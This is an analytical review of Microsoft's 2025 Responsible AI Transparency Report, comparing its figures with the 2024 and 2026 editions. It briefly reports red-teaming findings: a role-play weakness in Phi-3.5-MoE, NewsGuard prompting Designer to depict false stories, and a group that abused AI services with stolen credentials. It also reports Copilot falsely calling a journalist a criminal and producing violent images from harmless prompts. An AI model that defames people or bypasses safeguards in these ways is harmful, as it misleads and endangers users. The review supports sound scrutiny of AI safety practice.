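However, anyone can download Phi-4-multimodal and run it without the system message, and the 27% figure applies to the model in that state. Microsoft says it "subsequently mitigated" the risk, but the protection depends on each developer using the system message.

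Microsoft also found "very minimal differences" in how accurately the model transcribed speech from men and women in three age bands from 17 to 65, across ten regional varieties of language. The test didn't compare racial groups, although the 2020 speech-to-text study had found a gap between them.

### Copilot Voice and Smart Impression

OpenAI tested GPT-4o, the model behind Copilot Voice, for a similar risk. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the model's rate of correct responses to requests to identify sensitive traits was 24 points higher than an early version's. OpenAI separates guesses about traits that a recording could plausibly reveal from guesses with no basis in the audio. The Phi test doesn't make this useful distinction.

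Smart Impression drafts the summary section of a radiology report from the radiologist's own findings. The main risk is that a draft will add a finding or leave out a finding's location in the body. The tool writes a draft only when a radiologist asks for one, and the radiologist must approve it before it can enter a patient's record. Microsoft first tried it with over 100 radiologists, who produced 40,000 reports. By the end of a later public trial, radiologists were accepting half the drafts unchanged and almost three-quarters with at most minor edits.

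These figures suggest that the tool is useful, but they don't measure its accuracy, because a busy radiologist may approve a draft with a mistake in it or rewrite a correct one for style. Microsoft had practising radiologists check drafts for specific errors before each release, which gives better evidence than the acceptance rate, but it doesn't publish the error rates.

### Two outside checks

The report cites an outside test of one model and an outside audit of one product. The test is AILuminate, which the industry and academic group MLCommons released in December 2024. It sends a chat model 24,000 prompts covering 12 types of hazard, and other AI models grade the answers. Phi-3.5-MoE received "very good", the second-highest of five grades.

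Microsoft staff helped develop AILuminate, but the models tested had no advance access to the prompts or the grader, which makes the result more independent than Microsoft's own tests. The test covers only English text and users with no more than moderate skill at attacking models. Since it consists of individual prompts, it could miss the role-play weakness that the AI Red Team found in the same model.

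Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook, gained certification in early 2025 under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. An independent auditor confirmed that Microsoft had a suitable system for managing the product's risks. The certificate is good evidence that Microsoft has the procedures it describes, but an auditor can approve procedures for handling errors without measuring how many errors Copilot makes.

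### Did every incident involve an attacker?

Microsoft states that every "incident-level event" in 2024 involved people trying to misuse its products or get past its security, and that none resulted from AI malfunctions or arose during benign use. For example, in a US court case that became public in January 2025, Microsoft accused an international group of using stolen customer credentials to break into AI services, altering the services and selling access to others. Microsoft cut off the group's access and seized a website the group relied on.

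The broader claim depends on what counts as an incident. Microsoft's experts decide whether each report warrants an incident response, but the company doesn't publish their criteria, the number of incidents or the number of reports they turned down. A harmful error in ordinary use could therefore go uncounted because the experts considered it too minor or handled it as a routine fault.

In 2024 Copilot falsely described Martin Bernklau, a German journalist, as the perpetrator of crimes he had covered as a court reporter. In March 2024 Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission that Copilot Designer, the company's image generator, produced violent and sexualised pictures even from harmless prompts. Microsoft said it was committed to addressing employees' concerns under its policies. Jones had been deliberately testing the product, but his complaint was partly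 about what ordinary users might see.

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who are red teamers at Microsoft, write that harmful content is "probably worse" when a user triggers it by accident than when an attacker deliberately elicits it, and that most safety research overlooks such accidents. Microsoft may have classed both the Bernklau and Jones cases as less than incidents. If so, its claim could be accurate, but customers would learn very little from it about how often Copilot fails in normal use.

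## What changed from the 2024 edition, and how the report was received

The first edition of Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* came out in May 2024. Five of its main counts appear again in the 2025 edition.

| | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI tools for customers | 30 | 30 |
| Features in those tools | More than 100 | More than 155, of which 42 came out in 2024 |
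| Transparency Notes since 2019 | 33 | 40 |
| Employees who had completed the ethics course | 99% | 99% |
| Generative AI's share of Sensitive Uses cases | Nearly 70% (in 2023) | 77% (in 2024) |

These figures measure how much Microsoft did, not whether its products became safer. A new filter prevents harm only if customers switch it on and it works, and Microsoft doesn't report how many customers use each feature. Microsoft may have published seven more Transparency Notes only because it sells more platform services, each of which must have one. To show that its products had become safer, it would need something like a rate of harmful responses, measured the same way in both years.

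The feature counts are also hard to reconcile. The total rose by about 55, but only 42 features came out in 2024, and the first edition had probably already counted some of those. The rest may date from early 2025, or Microsoft may have changed what it counts as a feature.

The rise from 70% to 77% doesn't show that reviewers saw more generative AI cases. In 2023 there were 300 cases, so about 200 involved generative AI. In 2024, 77% would be about 190 cases if the total had fallen to 250, or about 310 if it had risen to 400.

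### What Microsoft added

The most prominent new figure is the 1,300 or more generative AI cases submitted in 2024, about 25 a week. Microsoft says a growing number came from teams switching to a newer model, adding images or sound, or supporting more languages, so one product could account for several cases in a year.

The 2024 edition explains these reviews in more detail. Senior experts examined a team's tests and safeguards and could set further requirements before launch. Microsoft writes that if the experts found gaps, they worked with the product team and its leaders to "agree on further mitigations and next steps". This sounds more like a negotiation than a veto, though the experts may have had more power than the wording suggests.

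Microsoft also launched an internal workflow tool that puts the requirements of the Responsible AI Standard in one place. In mid-September 2024 it added a dashboard that tracks how widely teams across the company have adopted the tool and whether they have completed their requirements. The dashboard could provide the evidence of compliance that the 2025 report lacks, but Microsoft publishes no figures from it. The share of released products that had met every requirement would be more useful to readers than the number of cases.

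The 2025 report also adds a description of the "policy-to-implementation pipeline", Microsoft's process for creating internal rules in response to new problems. The Office of Responsible AI first decides which rules it needs, based on new laws, red teaming, product plans and past incidents. While it drafts and consults on a rule, a separate engineering team prepares tools and technical instructions. Microsoft introduces the rule and the tools to product teams together, before the rule takes effect.

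This arrangement is sensible because engineers who have to test for a new risk also get a way to do it. Drafting rules takes time, so the Sensitive Uses team issues early guidance on new technologies. In 2024 it drafted guidance on audio, image editing and AI agents. Microsoft doesn't report how long a rule takes to go through the whole process.

The 2025 edition also has a wider scope. The 2024 edition describes how Microsoft builds "generative applications", and its case studies are about products such as GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. The 2025 edition covers "generative AI systems and models". Microsoft's red teamers were already testing models by 2024, but the 2025 edition describes new internal rules for models and includes the case study on Phi.

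### What Microsoft left out

The 2025 report omits the yearly number of Sensitive Uses submissions, but later figures allow a rough estimate. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) gives a total of more than 1,900 since 2019, including more than 450 between July 2025 and June 2026. The 2024 edition reported just over 900. That leaves about 550 for the eighteen months from January 2024 to June 2025, or roughly 370 a year, compared with 300 in 2023. These figures are rounded, and the 900 may include some cases from early 2024. Still, the yearly number probably rose, so Microsoft doesn't seem to have omitted it to hide a decline.

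The 2025 edition also omits the size of the responsible AI community, though it describes its members' roles in more detail. In the 2024 edition, Microsoft reported that more than 400 people worked on responsible AI, over half of them full time, and that it had more than 140 champions in its product and sales teams. Without a current headcount, readers can't judge whether Microsoft had enough reviewers for 1,300 cases.

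The 2024 edition also had a short passage on working with OpenAI. It explained that both companies could independently sell advanced technology developed by OpenAI, and that their safety work was based on OpenAI's research and risk policy as well as Microsoft's Standard. The 2025 edition often mentions OpenAI's models but doesn't describe the partnership. Little was lost, because the old passage didn't explain which company tested what. But Microsoft could have expanded the passage, given how many of its products depend on OpenAI's models.

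Some of the 2024 case studies also had better figures than those in the 2025 report. Copilot Studio lets customers build their own chatbots, and one risk was that these bots would give answers their source documents didn't support. After Microsoft changed the bots' standing instructions, the pass rate on relevant questions rose from 88.6% to 95.7%. The bots also declined fewer questions, so the improvement didn't come from refusing more often. Microsoft doesn't give the number of test questions, but none of the 2025 case studies on applications includes even an error rate before and after a fix.

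### NewsGuard's test of Microsoft Designer

The most important omission from the 2025 report is an outside test with a published failure rate. For the 2024 edition, Microsoft worked with NewsGuard, an organisation of journalists that rates news sources, to test Microsoft Designer, which makes images from text. NewsGuard asked Designer for pictures that supported well-known false stories about politics, international affairs and elections. Of the 275 images Designer produced, 12% (about 33) had problematic content.

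Microsoft then improved Designer's filters, prompt blocking and standing instructions, and ran its own retest. This time 3.6% of the images were problematic, but it isn't clear out of how many. Microsoft writes that it reran the prompts that had led to problematic images. With 33 images, though, one failure would be 3.0% and two would be 6.1%. Ten failures among 275 images would be 3.6%, which suggests that Microsoft may have rerun all the prompts, but one failure among 28 images would also fit.

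The two readings lead to very different results:

- If Microsoft reran every prompt, the failure rate fell from 12% to 3.6%, a cut of 70%.
- If it reran only the prompts that had failed, the overall rate fell to about 0.4%, which is 3.6% of 12%. This assumes that the other prompts would still have produced acceptable images.

The retest has other weaknesses. An image generator can produce a different picture each time it gets the same prompt, so some prompts that failed the first time would pass the second time without any fix. Microsoft also knew the prompts when it improved the safeguards, and it judged the new images itself. A fairer retest would have had NewsGuard write new prompts on similar subjects.

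The original 12% is more convincing, but NewsGuard was trying to make Designer fail, so the figure doesn't show how often it fails in ordinary use. The 2025 edition has no equivalent figure. Its outside test of a Phi model produced a grade, and its outside audit of Microsoft 365 Copilot covered management procedures. Microsoft also describes new safeguards for the 2024 elections, such as setting its image tools to refuse requests for pictures of named candidates, but doesn't report how often these safeguards failed.

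### The promise of outside red teaming

In July 2023, Microsoft promised that outside experts would attack its new, highly capable models before release. The 2024 edition shows that the company wasn't yet ready to do this routinely. Microsoft wrote that it was "building external red teaming capacity" and that the outside testers would cover particularly sensitive capabilities, including those related to biosecurity and cybersecurity.

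The 2025 edition has no update on this work. It mentions outside red teams only in the case study on Copilot Voice, which runs on an OpenAI model. Their testing doesn't show whether Microsoft could arrange for outsiders to test its own models' ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks.

The 2026 edition is much more specific. Over the previous year, Microsoft worked with ten firms that specialise in general AI risks and red teaming, and with eight firms and government research institutes with expertise in severe risks, including biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Microsoft also has agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute for evaluators with national security expertise to examine its models and systems.

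By 2026 Microsoft had built much of the capacity it described in 2024. But it doesn't say which models each group tested before release, what the testers found or whether it delayed a launch as a result. Its short account of MAI-Thinking-1, a general-purpose model it released more widely in August 2026, lists cyber misuse as a key risk but doesn't mention outside testers, so readers can't check whether Microsoft kept the 2023 promise for that model.

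The new External Red Team Alliance gives unrestricted research funding to laboratories at 18 universities on six continents. Microsoft hopes to build a network of specialists who can take part in red teaming, but describes this as a future step. The funding therefore doesn't make the universities outside testers of Microsoft's products, though it may well produce good independent research.

### Later figures and rules

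The 2026 edition also has higher review counts, but the three editions cover different periods and count different things.

| | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive Uses | 300 submissions in 2023 | No total | More than 450 reviews, July 2025 to June 2026 |
| Generative AI reviews before release | No total | More than 1,300 cases in 2024 | Nearly 2,500 product and feature reviews, July 2025 to June 2026 |

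Reviews of generative AI may have nearly doubled, but the increase is hard to interpret because Microsoft variously calls the 2,500 "cases", "releases" and reviews of "features or products". If teams began to submit each feature separately, the count would rise even if they released the same number of products. The yearly figures also leave out the first half of 2025.

Microsoft also changed its breakdown of Sensitive Uses cases. It reports that more than 30% involved AI agents or similar autonomous uses and that nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers, instead of reporting generative AI's share. The new categories suit the newer technology better, but they can't be used to extend the earlier series, in which generative AI's share rose from nearly 70% to 77%.

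The rewritten Responsible AI Standard sets core requirements for every model, platform service or application, depending on its type. It adds scenario requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as when a system can act as an agent. For example, a new policy on sensitive interactions covers chatbots that hold open-ended conversations and remember their users. It requires measures to stop these chatbots from behaving as if they were human and to help users avoid emotional entanglement, with extra protection for young people.

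Microsoft also changed how it decides which requirements apply. Employees answer a few factual questions, and software then assigns the requirements. New quality checks are meant to catch mistakes. These changes could make teams less likely to misjudge their own products, but Microsoft doesn't report how often the checks found an error. The 2026 edition summarises the new Standard without reproducing its full text, so readers can't use it to judge how strict the wording is, as they can with the 2022 version.

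Two plans from the 2025 edition led to published documents. Microsoft had said it would release information about the content used to train its general-purpose models, and it has since published data summaries for models including MAI-Image-1, an image generator. It had also planned to explain more clearly which tasks belong to Microsoft and which to its customers. Since January 2026 it has published 20 documents that do this for applications and platform services.

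The clearest improvement is in incident reporting. The 2025 edition stated that every incident in 2024 involved malicious use, but didn't give the number of incidents or reports. The 2026 edition states that Microsoft's security response centre received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, of which more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft classed 13% of cases as "AI-derived harm" and 28% as "not a vulnerability". If those percentages refer to the 600 or so full cases, about 80 involved harm from AI. Microsoft doesn't say how serious these cases were or how many arose in ordinary use, so the new figures can't be used to check its claim about 2024.

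### Reception

There seems to be little detailed independent criticism of the 2025 report from journalists, researchers, campaign groups or shareholders. Outside commentary on Microsoft's programme has mostly been about other documents and events, such as the red teamers' research paper and the EU's Code of Practice.

Microsoft received comments on the first edition. In the foreword to the second, it thanks stakeholders around the world and writes that their insights informed the new report. But it doesn't publish the comments or identify the resulting changes, so readers can't tell whether anyone asked for failure rates or objected to the removal of some figures.

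The report is more open about feedback on Microsoft's products. Customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot complained that they couldn't turn off web searches without also turning off other features, so in November 2024 Microsoft added a separate setting for administrators. This is good evidence that Microsoft listens to customers on a practical matter, though business customers have more influence over the company than most members of the public.

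Microsoft also sought advice from 20 fellows in a programme on AI in the Global South, which it runs with the Stimson Center, a US research institute. The fellows commented on the second version of Microsoft's rules, the Responsible AI Standard, and on its book about global AI governance. Their advice may have improved both, but Microsoft sponsors the programme and the fellows weren't reviewing the transparency report.

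The lack of criticism shouldn't be mistaken for approval, since a reviewer who wanted to test the report's main claims would need Microsoft's cooperation.
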